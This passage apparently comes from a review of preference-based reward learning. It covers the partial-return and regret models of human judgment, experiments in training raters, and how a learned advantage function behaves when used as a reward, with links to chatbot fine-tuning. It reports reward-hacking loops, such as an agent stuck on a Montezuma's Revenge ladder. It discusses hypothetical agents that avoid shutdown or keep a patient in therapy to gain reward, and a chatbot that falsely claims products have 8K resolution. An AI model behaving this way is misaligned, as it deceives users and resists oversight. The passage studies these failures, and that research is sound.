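Designers can't use this method in practice, because calculating either score requires the reward function they are trying to learn. The experiment shows how people respond when following a model takes almost no effort.

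### Teaching people to calculate the score

The next experiment removed the numbers from the comparison screen and taught people to work out the score themselves. Each group had 10 people, recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies.

The partial return group learned to calculate the "score so far" and practised on three clips. They then practised comparing clips in three sets of six. They did the first set without guidance, the second after a worked example and the third after a warning against picking a path because the van "looks like it might achieve a higher score in the future". They received feedback on the last two sets.

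The regret group also began with the "score so far". They then learned the "biggest possible score increase", which is the value of the clip's last state, and added the two to get the "biggest possible final score". The researchers left out the value of the first state, which cancelled out because both clips in a pair now started in the same place. The experiment therefore can't show whether people learn to allow for different starting points. People in the original delivery study allowed for them only about half as much as regret requires.

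All three groups then judged the same 500 pairs, 50 per person. Every question for the trained groups included a reminder of their score, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", while the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The results therefore combine the effects of training and wording.

Training people to judge by either score made their answers fit that score significantly better ($p < 0.01$). Agreement with partial return rose by 22 percentage points. Agreement with regret rose by only 7 points, because the control group already agreed with regret on more than two thirds of the pairs. People trained on regret also found their rule more convincing than people trained on partial return found theirs. When asked how often they had agreed that the path with the better score was the better path, the regret group averaged 6.3 out of 7 and the partial return group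 averaged 4.2.

These results are less secure than the $p$-values suggest, because the hundreds of answers compared came from only 10 people per group, and one or two unusual participants could have a large effect. The researchers also replaced anyone who failed a comprehension check or chose a clip with a collision. They excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial return group and only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

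### Why better answers did not always give better rewards

Partial return training changed people's answers as intended, but the partial return learner still did poorly with those answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the constant discussed earlier, which partial return comparisons can't determine unless enough clips end early. They used random actions to imitate more realistic data collection, rather than selecting such clips by hand as Knox and colleagues had. In 72 of the 500 pairs, one clip ended early, which was apparently too few.

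To test the explanation, the researchers added 50 pairs in which one clip reached the destination early and the other didn't end. A program labelled these pairs by partial return under the true rewards. With the extra pairs, the partial return learner found near-optimal policies more often for every group and every size of training set, while the regret learner did about as well as before. This supports the explanation, though they say only that the missing pairs were at least part of the cause.

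Without the extra pairs, the partial return learner did better with larger sets of answers from people trained on regret than with answers from people trained on partial return. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that it had learned something close to the optimal advantage function, which can produce good behaviour when an agent treats it as a reward.

### Teaching in one task and testing in another

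To calculate scores for the lessons, designers need a task with known rewards. They could teach people on a practice task and then ask them to judge a different one, as long as the lesson carries over. The researchers tested whether it does by giving the same lessons in the delivery game and then introducing a game in which a spaceship flies to Earth. The reward was −5 for each step, or −15 in an asteroid field, 50 for reaching Earth and −100 for a fatal collision. Each group again had 10 people, and the control group also learned both games.

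Partial return training raised the match by 26 points and significantly improved the fit ($p < 0.01$). Regret training had no measurable effect on choices, with a match of 72.6%, compared with 72.9% in the control group.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game was too tiring. In a survey, the regret group reported more difficulty focusing than the partial return group (2.4 compared with 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 7) and rated themselves less able to work out their score (4.6 compared with 6.0). Both differences were significant, although 2.4 is still close to the "very easy" end of the scale. The regret group nevertheless agreed more with the rule they had learned (6.6 compared with 4.8). The researchers note that the control group's answers already fitted regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement. They suggest teaching people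 to judge regret by intuition instead of calculation.

The regret learner still found near-optimal policies more often with the trained group's answers than with the control group's. The difference may come from which answers happened to be informative, or from chance. Better agreement with regret can't easily explain it, because that agreement had not improved.

### Changing only the question

Training also takes time. People who learned a score needed about twice as long to complete the study as those who didn't. Changing the question costs almost nothing and doesn't require a known reward function. The researchers compared three wordings in the original delivery game, with 9 people per group:

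| Group | Question |
|---|---|
| Control | "Which path do you prefer?" |
| Partial return | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" |
| Regret | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" |

The researchers chose the last two by a vote among themselves. Their other candidates included "Which path is more likely to be taken by an expert?" for regret.

Asking about immediate outcomes raised the match with partial return by 10 points, and the fit improved significantly ($p < 0.05$). Asking about decision-making made no clear difference. The cross-entropy loss under regret fell slightly ($p = 0.685$), but the match got worse by about 1 point. Both wordings led to better policies than the control question, but the decision-making question again did so without measurably changing how people judged.

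Even people asked about immediate outcomes seemed to look ahead. When the researchers plotted the answers, the change in state value seemed to affect choices in all three groups.

In this experiment, 33 of the 60 recruits failed the checks. The researchers had planned for 10 people per group but couldn't find a tenth for the regret question before the pool of available participants might have changed.

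### Good decisions and lucky results

Regret and change in expected return can differ only where chance is involved, so the revised paper includes an experiment with the random tunnels described earlier. Entering either of the two leftmost tunnels was a good decision, and entering either of the two on the right was a mistake.

Suppose the vehicle can expect a return of 45 from where it is. A nearby tunnel is equally likely to take it to a place where it can still get 49 or to one where it can get only 31. The tunnel is worth 40 on average, so entering it has a regret of 5 wherever the vehicle comes out. The change in expected return is +4 after the lucky exit and −14 after the unlucky one. If another clip shows the vehicle taking the best ordinary step, its regret and its change in expected return are both 0. A person who judges decisions will almost always prefer that clip, while one who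 judges results will usually prefer the lucky trip through the tunnel.

The researchers again compared three questions, with 10 people per group. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers asked a third group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge by change in expected return, considering both the rewards in the clip and where the vehicle ended up.

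Neither question had a significant effect on the score it targeted ($p = 0.412$ for regret and $p = 0.876$ for change in expected return). The match with regret was about 5 points lower in the group asked about decision-making than in the control group.

However, the "start with" question made answers fit regret significantly better than the control group's did, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had not intended. The main text reports this as $p < 0.05$ and the appendix as $p < 0.01$. The researchers take the result as evidence that wording can move people towards judging by regret.

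Another possible explanation is that people asked the "start with" question understood the task better or chose more consistently, since their answers had the lowest loss under both models. The researchers make the same argument about the displayed scores. The two scores also agree on any pair in which neither vehicle enters a tunnel, and many clips of three random moves probably contain no tunnel. Better answers on those pairs would improve the fit of both models.

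The policies are also inconclusive. The "start with" question led to better policies when the learner assumed that people judge by change in expected return. When the learner assumed that they judge by regret, the decision-making question improved the policies only with larger training sets. With smaller ones, it made no difference or made them worse.

### What people judged by without being steered

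The control groups provide some of the best evidence on how people judge when nobody tells them which score to use. In all four experiments without chance, their answers matched regret more often than partial return. The gap was 7 points in the experiment where the other groups saw scores on the screen, and 13 to 15 points in the other three.

The larger gaps are more informative about ordinary comparisons. In the experiment with displayed scores, the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which partial return and regret disagree, as in the original delivery study. The other experiments mostly used random actions, and regret still did better. Part of its lead probably comes from ties, since two random three-step drives often have the same partial return, even when one van has moved closer to the destination.

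These groups had some training, since they had all learned the rewards and played the game. In the experiment with displayed scores, the practice rounds also showed the control group the "opportunity cost", which may have made them think about regret. In the other experiments without chance, the practice rounds showed and explained only the score so far. This should have favoured partial return, if anything, so it can't explain why people's answers were closer to regret.

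The control group from the experiment with displayed scores may not be new evidence, because it may share much of its data with the original delivery study. Both had 50 people. The control group had 375 pairs in its second round, and 375 of the original study's 1,812 answers came from outside the first round. The other control groups came from a different website and judged different pairs.

With tunnels, the control group's choices matched change in expected return on 67.8% of pairs and regret on 65.9%. This difference is too small to show whether people in this game had outcome bias, meaning that they judged the result rather than the decision.

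### Whether influenced answers still reflect what people want

One objection is that people who have learned how to answer may stop expressing their own preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they don't try to change the reward function in a person's head, only how the person uses it to choose between clips. Someone who wants fast deliveries can still want them after learning to count only the rewards inside a clip. If the learning algorithm also assumes partial return, it can interpret the new answers correctly.

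The experiments are consistent with this reply but can't confirm it for people's own goals, because the researchers taught participants what to value in a game where they had little reason to want anything else. A person judging a household robot brings their own standards, and without a known reward function, researchers can't check whether training has changed those standards. Incomplete training could also mislead the learning algorithm, because people would then judge partly by the score they were taught and partly by their own.

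Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make a more general version of the objection in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that people often make up an answer on the spot, influenced by the wording and context, and that a genuine preference should stay the same across equivalent wordings. In two datasets of judgments about language models, removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

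The shifts in the delivery game are consistent with people having genuine preferences, because the questions were not equivalent. A person with settled goals can think that one path has better immediate outcomes and the other reflects better decisions. The control question may be less clear than the others, since each person can choose their own standard. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a similar problem with the word "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. A more specific question could reduce such differences, but designers would still have to choose the right standard.

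Regret is not necessarily the right standard to teach people. Training them to follow it more closely could worsen the problem that Dandekar and colleagues describe, in which judges assume that an agent will behave perfectly when it will actually make mistakes.

All five experiments used grid games with simple rewards, so they don't show whether the methods would work for robots or long conversations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest testing the methods in more complex tasks and collecting separate sets of answers based on different scores. In the earlier lottery example, answers based on partial return would show that winning is better than losing, and answers based on regret would show that buying a ticket is a mistake. A learner could use both sets if each answer were labelled with the question the person had answered.

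## Using a learned advantage function as if it were reward

Most learning algorithms assume that people judge by partial return, even though regret predicted people's choices better in the delivery game. Knox and colleagues found in 2023 that if people judge by regret, such an algorithm learns the optimal advantage function and then uses it as a reward function. This does no harm if the learned function is exact and the task stays the same, but an error in the function or a change in the task can stop the agent from ever reaching its goal.

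### The same function under two names

Both preference models use the same logistic formula and score a segment by adding up one number per step. If we call that number $g$, a single score covers both:

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_t g(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The function $g$ is the reward $r(s, a, s')$ if a person judges by partial return, and the optimal advantage $A^*(s, a)$ if they judge by regret. The algorithm fits $g$ to the recorded choices with the usual cross-entropy loss, and the result is the same whether its designers call it a reward or an advantage.

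The designers' assumption affects only how they use $g$. If they assume partial return, they treat $g$ as a reward function and use reinforcement learning to find a policy that maximises its sum over time. If they assume regret, they treat $g$ as an advantage function, and the agent acts greedily, taking the action with the highest $g$ in each state. This requires no further training.

On the grid from the earlier sections, every step has a true reward of −1. A person who judges by regret scores a step towards the goal as 0 and a step away as −2. A learner that assumes partial return would treat these scores as rewards and infer that the person cares about the direction of each step.

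### Why an exact advantage function does no harm

Suppose the learner recovers $A^*$ exactly and the agent then maximises its sum. As in the earlier grid example, the best possible return from every state is then 0, because the best action always scores 0 and no action scores more. The new action values therefore equal the scores themselves:

$$Q^*_{\text{new}}(s, a) = A^*(s, a) + \gamma \cdot 0 = A^*(s, a)$$

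The actions with an advantage of 0 are the best actions under both the new reward and the true reward.

The discount factor no longer matters either, because it only multiplies zeros. In an earlier example, an agent could take a reward of 1 now or wait two steps for a reward of 2. For a person with a discount factor of 0.9, waiting has an advantage of 0 and taking the 1 has an advantage of −0.62. With a discount factor of 0.5, an agent trained on these advantages still waits, whereas an agent trained on the true rewards takes the 1.

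An exception arises when the true task has no discounting and no cost for delay. In a maze where the only reward is 1 for escaping, an agent that wanders can still escape later, so wandering has an advantage of 0. An agent that maximises the sum of advantages could therefore wander forever without lowering its total. Acting greedily has the same weakness, since several actions tie for the highest advantage.

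### Advantage as a shaped reward

Designers often add rewards for progress to help an agent learn faster. This is called reward shaping, and it can easily go wrong. Marklund and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for moving closer to its goal. It learned to circle the goal at varying distances, collecting the reward repeatedly without arriving.

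Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that potential shaping avoids this. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each reward, so the agent gains a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential $\Phi$ but loses the same amount by moving back. Without discounting, the additions cancel around any loop, so the agent gains nothing by circling. Over a whole trajectory that ends in a terminal state, they add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, no other kind of addition is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

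They singled out $V^*$ as an especially useful potential. In a deterministic task, it turns the reward into exactly $A^*$:

$$r(s, a, s') + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s) = A^*(s, a)$$

In a task with random transitions, the left side also includes luck, which averages zero, so its average is still $A^*$. An agent trained on advantages therefore receives a heavily shaped version of the true reward. The true reward on the grid is −1 for every step, so the agent can't learn which direction is better until it has found the goal. With advantages, the reward for each step immediately shows whether that step was good.

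Knox and colleagues measured the effect in 100 random grid tasks using Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates action values by trial and error. It learned fastest with the exact advantages, more slowly with advantages learned from 100,000 simulated comparisons, and slowest with the true reward. The set-up probably favoured the advantages, because they tuned the algorithm on ten learned advantage functions and started all its estimates at 0, which is already the correct value for the best actions when advantages serve as rewards.

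An agent that acted greedily on the learned advantages did better than all three. It needed no trial and error, because the function already showed which action to take.

### How an error can stop the agent from finishing

In practice, the learner gets only an approximation of $A^*$. It is especially likely to add the same constant to every score, because comparisons between segments of equal length can't reveal this error.

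In an example corridor, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step back has an advantage of −2. The table shows what happens if the learned advantages are all too high by the same amount and the agent treats them as undiscounted rewards.

| Error in every score | Step towards the goal | Step back | One step back and one forward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | Agent finishes |
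| +0.9 | 0.9 | −1.1 | −0.2 | Agent finishes |
| +1.1 | 1.1 | −0.9 | +0.2 | Agent never finishes |

With an error of 1.1, the agent gains 0.2 each time it steps back and forward again. Reaching the goal would give it 1.1 once and end the task, so it can always get more by continuing to loop. With an error of 0.9, the agent loses 0.2 on each loop, so it goes straight to the goal. An agent that acts greedily goes straight to the goal in all three cases, because a step towards the goal always has the higher score.

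The limit is 1 here because the true reward for each step is -1. In a deterministic task without discounting, the advantages around a loop add up to the true rewards around it, since the values of the first and last states cancel. A constant error therefore traps the agent once it exceeds the smallest average loss per step of any loop. In the delivery game, moving onto a white cell with a coin has a reward of 0. If two such cells were adjacent, driving back and forth between them would give a total reward of 0, and any positive error would trap the van.

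Discounting helps a little, because delay makes the final step worth less. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent in the corridor would still finish if the error were 1.1, but if it were 1.2, the agent would push against a wall forever, earning 0.2 per step.

A negative error has the opposite effect. If the best policy is to keep going forever, every good step gets a slightly negative reward, so an agent that doesn't discount will end the task to avoid accumulating more.

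Researchers who train agents from demonstrations have found similar biases. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks, includes two tests in which the agent can either keep moving between two states until time runs out or end the task early. Every reward is +1 in one test and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well in the second test and badly in the first, so testing it only on tasks that suit its bias would make it look better than it is.

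*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) proposes giving a positive reward for actions the expert would take and an equally large negative reward for all others. In the corridor, going back would then cancel the reward for going forward.

### Predicting which method does better

Knox and colleagues expected the best loop to determine how the two uses of the learned function would compare. The best loop is the segment with the highest total score among those that start and end in the same state. If its total is positive, an agent trained to maximise the scores avoids finishing. If it is negative, the agent finishes as soon as that gives a higher total score than continuing. This leads to the following predictions about which method does at least as well as the other.

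| Best loop under the learned scores | Finishing is best | Never finishing is best |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Acting greedily | Training on the scores as rewards |
| Negative | Training on the scores as rewards | Acting greedily |

The preprint and the conference version both print these four entries the other way round. That contradicts the paper's explanation, because an agent that loops forever can't do better than a greedy one in a task where finishing is best.

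The researchers tested the idea on 90 grids of at most ten cells. The best policy was to finish in 60 of them and to continue forever in the other 30. They varied the number of comparisons (10, 100 or 1,000), the length of the segments (one or two steps) and whether the simulated judge made mistakes, which gave 1,080 runs. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference was in the predicted direction. In the other two, both methods were near-optimal and less than 0.1 apart on the scale described earlier.

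The two methods did equally well in 93% of the runs, but this figure includes any runs in which both failed. It also comes from grids so small that an agent has few ways to go wrong. A designer could calculate the best loop in such a grid after training, but Knox and colleagues could not explain what makes the loop's total positive or negative. They therefore warn designers not to rely on that total to tell whether an agent will avoid finishing.

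### Correcting the scores

The problem arises in states where the best action does not score 0. One remedy is to subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores in that state, so that the best action always scores 0. Training on the scores then gives the same behaviour as always choosing the highest-scoring action. The researchers confirmed this in 90 small grids.

They still advise against the correction, because it is safe only if people judge by regret, and designers who are sure of that can have the agent act greedily instead. If people judge by partial return, the correction can destroy the reward function. On the grid, every action has a reward of −1, so subtracting the highest score would turn every reward into 0 and leave the agent with no reason to reach the goal.

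The other remedy is the one described earlier for partial return, which is to include steps after the task has ended, with a fixed score of 0. Suppose one segment shows the agent reaching the goal on its first step, followed by two steps after the end. Another shows three steps towards the goal from further away. Neither contains a mistake, so a person who judges by regret chooses each half the time. If all the learned scores were too high by 1.1, the segments would total 1.1 and 3.3, and the formula would predict that the person picks the second segment 90% of the time. To fit the real choices, the learner has to reduce the error.

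In a test on 30 random grids, adding these steps significantly improved the performance of agents trained on the scores at every dataset size above 300 comparisons ($p < 0.0007$), but hardly affected greedy agents. (A caption in the paper swaps the two methods, but the main text and the appendix agree on which one improved.) The highest score in each state moved closer to 0, especially with more comparisons, but did not reach it, so some bias towards or against finishing remained.

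Designers can also avoid the problem by giving every task a fixed length. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, replacing early endings in most tasks with a penalty that the agent had to learn. They said they did so because the ending gives away information about the task. Knox and colleagues suspect that the practice became common partly because learning under the partial return assumption works badly when tasks vary in length.

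### When the short door is locked

Even an exact advantage function can fail if the task changes after training. For example, an agent in a hall can reach a goal through either of two doors. The goal is three steps away through one door and five through the other, and each step has a reward of −1. Taking the shorter route has an advantage of 0, and taking the longer one has an advantage of −2.

Now somebody locks the short door, so trying it leaves the agent in the hall. The table compares the agent's options under three reward functions that all lead to the same behaviour while the door is open.

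| Reward function | Each attempt at the locked door | Whole route through the long door |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | −5 |
| Old advantages, $A^*(s, a)$ | 0 | −2 |
| Shaped reward, $r + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, with old values | −1 | −2 |

An agent trained on the true reward soon leaves through the long door, because every attempt at the locked short door earns it −1. With the old advantages as reward, trying the locked door earns 0 and going around earns −2, so the agent stays at the locked door forever. An agent that acts greedily on the old advantages does the same.

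The shaped reward avoids this because it depends on the state the agent actually reaches, which is still the hall. The old advantage was calculated as if the agent gets through the short door. Potential shaping works even with out-of-date values because it preserves the best policies whatever the transitions are, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

However, letting the learned function depend on the next state isn't enough. If the door was never locked in training, no training clip can show an agent trying to open it and failing. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons leave the reward undetermined for transitions that can't happen in training, so a neural network could assign any number to the failed attempt. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that no learned reward with this kind of ambiguity can be guaranteed to work under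 all possible transitions and discount factors.

Whether people count luck matters here too. Suppose the short door sometimes sticks during training, so that some clips show an agent trying it and staying in the hall. Someone who judges by regret scores the attempt 0, because it was still the best choice, while someone who judges by change in expected return scores it −1 for the wasted step. The per-step score for change in expected return is exactly the shaped reward in the table, so a learner that assumes partial return could learn from the second person that being stuck is bad. It would learn from the first person that trying the door is always fine.

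Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had found the same weakness in rewards learned from demonstrations. Their basic method recovers the advantage function, which they call "heavily entangled" with the training task. To address this, they split the learned function into a reward that depends only on the current state and a separate shaping term. They prove that this reward matches the true reward up to a constant if the task is deterministic and the true reward also depends only on the state.

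Fu and colleagues tested this in a maze whose walls moved after training. Agents whose rewards depended on both states and actions tried to follow their old path, which was now blocked. Only agents with state-only rewards reliably reached the goal. In another test, the researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to crawl forward and scored 130, compared with 316 for a robot trained on the true reward. With the other methods, it did not move forward at all.

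### When the learned reward confuses means with ends

Knox and colleagues first concluded that mistaking advantage for reward is not ruinous on average over many runs. In the conference version, they conclude more cautiously that it is typically not ruinous once designers have dealt with tasks of varying length. In their slides, they ask whether anyone should use the learned advantage as a reward and answer "No!", but add that it works less badly than they had expected.

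Marklund and colleagues reach a more worrying conclusion about a related mistake, in which the learned reward includes the values of states. A state can be valuable because it is good in itself or because it leads to something good. If the learned reward doesn't separate the two, the agent may treat a means as an end.

Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal has a large reward, but afterwards the agent returns to the common state. If the goal is worth 100 and the agent needs an average of 100 attempts to leave the common state, a full round takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step.

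Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, staying there gives 5 per step, while a full round gives only 1.03 per step. The agent therefore stays and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Any learned reward above 0.99 for the intermediate state would have the same effect, even though the goal is worth 100.

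The researchers prove that, in this example, mixing even a little value into the reward leads to the worst result if the goal is valuable enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. They expect similar failures in other tasks where the agent can't often return to high-reward states but can easily stay in a state that merely leads to them.

As described earlier, this mistake can arise when people judge by bootstrapped return and the learner assumes partial return. The mistake is complete if rewards depend only on the state and every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, because the learner then treats the values of the next states as rewards. In the example, it would learn the following, up to a constant.

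| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 97 |
| Goal | 100 | 99 |

An agent trained on the exact advantage function would avoid this failure and move on, because staying in the intermediate state has an advantage of about −2 and moving on has an advantage of 0. The two papers agree on this, but they reach different conclusions because Knox and colleagues assume that people subtract the value of the state where a segment starts, while Marklund and colleagues assume that people ignore it.

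People in the delivery game did something in between, giving the start about half the weight that regret requires. For a single step, halving that weight leaves half the state's value in the score:

$$r + V^*(s') - \tfrac{1}{2}V^*(s) = A^*(s, a) + \tfrac{1}{2}V^*(s)$$

This holds exactly in a deterministic task and on average in the three-state example. If people judged that example this way, the learned reward for staying in the intermediate state would be about 47 per step, compared with about 1 for a full round, so the agent would stay. The reassuring result for exact advantages therefore depends on people following regret more closely than they did in the delivery game.

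Marklund and colleagues cite an example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to cross a ladder to reach a key. Agents trained on a reward learned from human feedback stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. They kept receiving learned reward there, whereas reaching the key would have completed the level and ended the game.

They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Its patients practise resisting a compulsion, for a minute at first and then for longer. If each short success earns learned reward, the therapist may repeat the one-minute exercise forever, because a cured patient would stop coming. A similar mistake could make an agent avoid being shut down. If people want it to shut down and each step towards shutdown earns learned reward, the agent can collect more by repeating the first steps and staying on.

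These two cases are hypothetical, and the theorem about slight mixtures covers only the three-state example. The researchers acknowledge that a reward learned in practice is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a way to correct rewards that an agent has learned to exploit. The method trains an agent on a reward function written by a designer, collects comparisons between the agent's behaviour and that of a safe reference policy, and learns a correction to add to the reward. Where the original reward ranks a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the reward for the rejected behaviour rather than raise it for the preferred one. For an agent stuck on a ladder, that would mean reducing the reward for the top rung.

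The method compares whole trajectories, which avoids much of the confusion between reward and value. In tests with simulated judges, it needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But it can correct only the mistakes that show up in the trajectories people compare.

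## Language-model fine-tuning as learning an advantage function

Knox and colleagues argue that companies training chatbots from human comparisons may be learning an advantage function and using it correctly, while believing it is a reward function. The paper's examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT and its forerunner InstructGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2.

### One reply as one action

In chatbot training, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the chatbot's whole reply. The user's next message produces the next state. Raters usually read a conversation and compare several candidate replies. Each reply is a segment with a single action, so its partial return is a single reward. The learner fits a score $g(s, a)$ to the raters' choices with the usual logistic formula and loss.

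The designers then train the chatbot to give the highest-scoring reply to each message, as if later turns did not count. This amounts to setting the discount factor to 0:

$$Q^*(s, a) = r(s, a) + 0 \cdot V^*(s') = r(s, a)$$

If $g$ is a reward function, this choice needs a justification, because conversations often last many turns and an agent would normally maximise the sum of its rewards over all of them. Comparisons of single replies can't show whether the choice is right, because they contain no information about the discount factor. Knox and colleagues found no explanation for the choice in the work they discuss.

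If $g$ is the optimal advantage, the same procedure is correct for any discount factor. The advantage of a reply includes its effect on later turns, so the best reply is always the one with the highest advantage. The code is the same under both readings, but the reason to expect it to work is different.

The readings also agree when a task has only one turn, such as summarising a text, because both scores then rank the replies in the same order.

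The argument requires raters to consider what each reply will lead to, but not to follow regret in every detail. Two replies to the same message share a start state, so its value cancels out in the comparison. People in the delivery game gave the start state too little weight, but that wouldn't matter here.

### Turns are not tokens

A chatbot writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. These choices form a sequence separate from the turns of the conversation, though Knox and colleagues say people often confuse the two. A reply of 300 tokens involves 300 choices, but the user responds only once, after the last one.

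OpenAI trained InstructGPT by treating each reply as a separate reinforcement learning task. The reward was 0 for every token except the last, where it was the learned score for the whole reply. A system trained this way can plan ahead within a reply while ignoring everything that happens after the reply ends.

Knox and colleagues' argument is about turns, and they take no position on whether designers should train the model token by token. If the learned score is an advantage, the model receives the advantage of the whole reply at the last token, and again the code stays the same.

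The word "advantage" adds to the confusion because PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT, estimates advantages during training. These are advantages over the current policy, $A^{\pi}$, not the optimal advantages that make up regret.

### A clarifying question

Suppose a user asks a chatbot who won the football final. Half of the people who send this message mean soccer and half mean American football. A right answer gets a reward of 10, a wrong one gets 0, and the conversation ends after either. If the chatbot guesses the sport, it gets 5 on average. If it asks which sport the user means, it gets no reward for the question but then answers correctly 90% of the time.

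| Reply | Expected reward now | Expected reward later | $Q^*$ | $A^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the sport and answer | 5 | 0 | 5 | −4 |
| Ask which sport | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

A rater who judges by partial return compares 5 with 0 and picks the guess 99% of the time, while a rater who judges by regret compares −4 with 0 and picks the question 98% of the time. The same training code therefore produces a chatbot that guesses when trained on the first rater's choices and one that asks when trained on the second's.

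Designers can't reliably fix the first chatbot by raising the discount factor to 1. Suppose raters also compare right and wrong answers given after the user has named the sport. The true rewards are 10 and 0, but learned rewards of 5 and −5 fit these comparisons equally well. The expected reward after asking is then $0.9 \times 5 - 0.1 \times 5 = 4$, which is less than the 5 for guessing, so a chatbot that plans ahead would still guess. Because raters only compare replies to the same conversation, the scores in each conversation can be off by a different constant. These offsets don't matter if the chatbot only chooses the best reply within one conversation, as it does under the advantage reading.

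Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, observe that chatbots often guess what an ambiguous request means. They suspect that raters who see only the next reply find it hard to judge how useful a clarifying question is, and so prefer a complete but presumptuous answer. If they are right, raters judge such replies by something closer to partial return, which counts against the view that fine-tuning learns an advantage function. But a rater who judges by regret might also reject the question, for example because they think the best reply would have covered each possible meaning of the request.

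Their solution is to continue the conversation before anyone compares the replies. A simulated user answers each clarifying question, the chatbot responds, and the comparison depends on whether the final answer is the one the user wanted. The researchers tested this on factual questions, many of them ambiguous, using three language models. The table shows F1 scores, from 0 to 100, for how well the answers matched those that different users expected.

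| Model | Before preference training | Trained with single-turn scores | Trained with later outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The single-turn scores came from an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. All the candidates in this test were clarifying questions, so the results show that later outcomes help identify good questions, but not that raters undervalue questions compared with answers. No human raters took part in the test.

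Even raters who look ahead may be wrong about what will happen. *RLHS* describes a shopping chatbot that knew the products' features, while its simulated customers had to ask about them. After training on ratings given before the customers saw what they had bought, the chatbot falsely told one customer that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. Satisfaction rose during training, but the customers' actual benefit fell below zero. A false claim can therefore get a high learned advantage if the rater believes it.

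### What would tell the readings apart

Comparisons over several turns could show which score raters use. In the football example, researchers could show some raters only the two replies and others the complete conversations. Someone who judges by partial return would prefer the guess when shown only the replies, but would usually prefer the question when shown the complete conversations, because its average total is 9 and the guess's is 5. Someone who judges by regret would prefer the question in both cases.

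The most useful evidence would come from showing people the same conversations cut off at different points. Complete conversations are not enough on their own, because if they start with the same message, both scores favour the question on average and can differ only through luck.

With longer segments, the chatbot can still choose the highest-scoring reply at each turn if the learned scores are advantages, but not if they are rewards. Designers who want a reward function that still works when users behave differently would need something like the regret algorithm from the delivery study. Knox and colleagues think that algorithm might need major changes to work for conversations.

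They argue for their reinterpretation on grounds of consistency, since it removes an unexplained assumption from chatbot training. They did not test it on people who rate chatbots.

### Human judgments of longer conversations

Data for such a test are still scarce. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *MUSIC* that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs, or of longer conversations that differ only in the last reply. They consider human comparisons of long conversations too expensive to collect at the scale training requires.

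They therefore generated pairs automatically. A language model played both the user and the chatbot, and in one conversation from each pair it received altered instructions that made every reply worse. Adding 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 existing ones produced a reward model that was better at guiding three-turn conversations, as judged by another language model. These pairs can teach a reward model to notice problems that build up over several turns, but they contain no information about how people judge.

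Some human data exist. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) notes that Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, provides preferences between whole conversations but no scores for individual turns. In the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets, which *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) uses, people judge candidate replies at each turn of their own conversations. *InterMT* (2025) comes closer to what the test needs, with 32,459 human annotations that cover both single turns and whole conversations, which contain images as well as text. Researchers would still have to check whether people's judgments of a reply change once they see what follows.

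Research on AI agents, which use tools over many steps, also increasingly compares whole trajectories. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), for example, compares pairs of trajectories on qualities such as planning and recovery from errors. Judging recovery requires considering more than one step, but a person could do that using either partial return or regret.

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), chatbots trained on comparisons of whole conversations clearly outperformed those trained on single turns. The paper suggests that it is hard to predict how a single reply will affect the rest of the conversation. But the judge was Google's Gemini Ultra model, so the result doesn't show what human raters can foresee.

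### Learning a score for each turn

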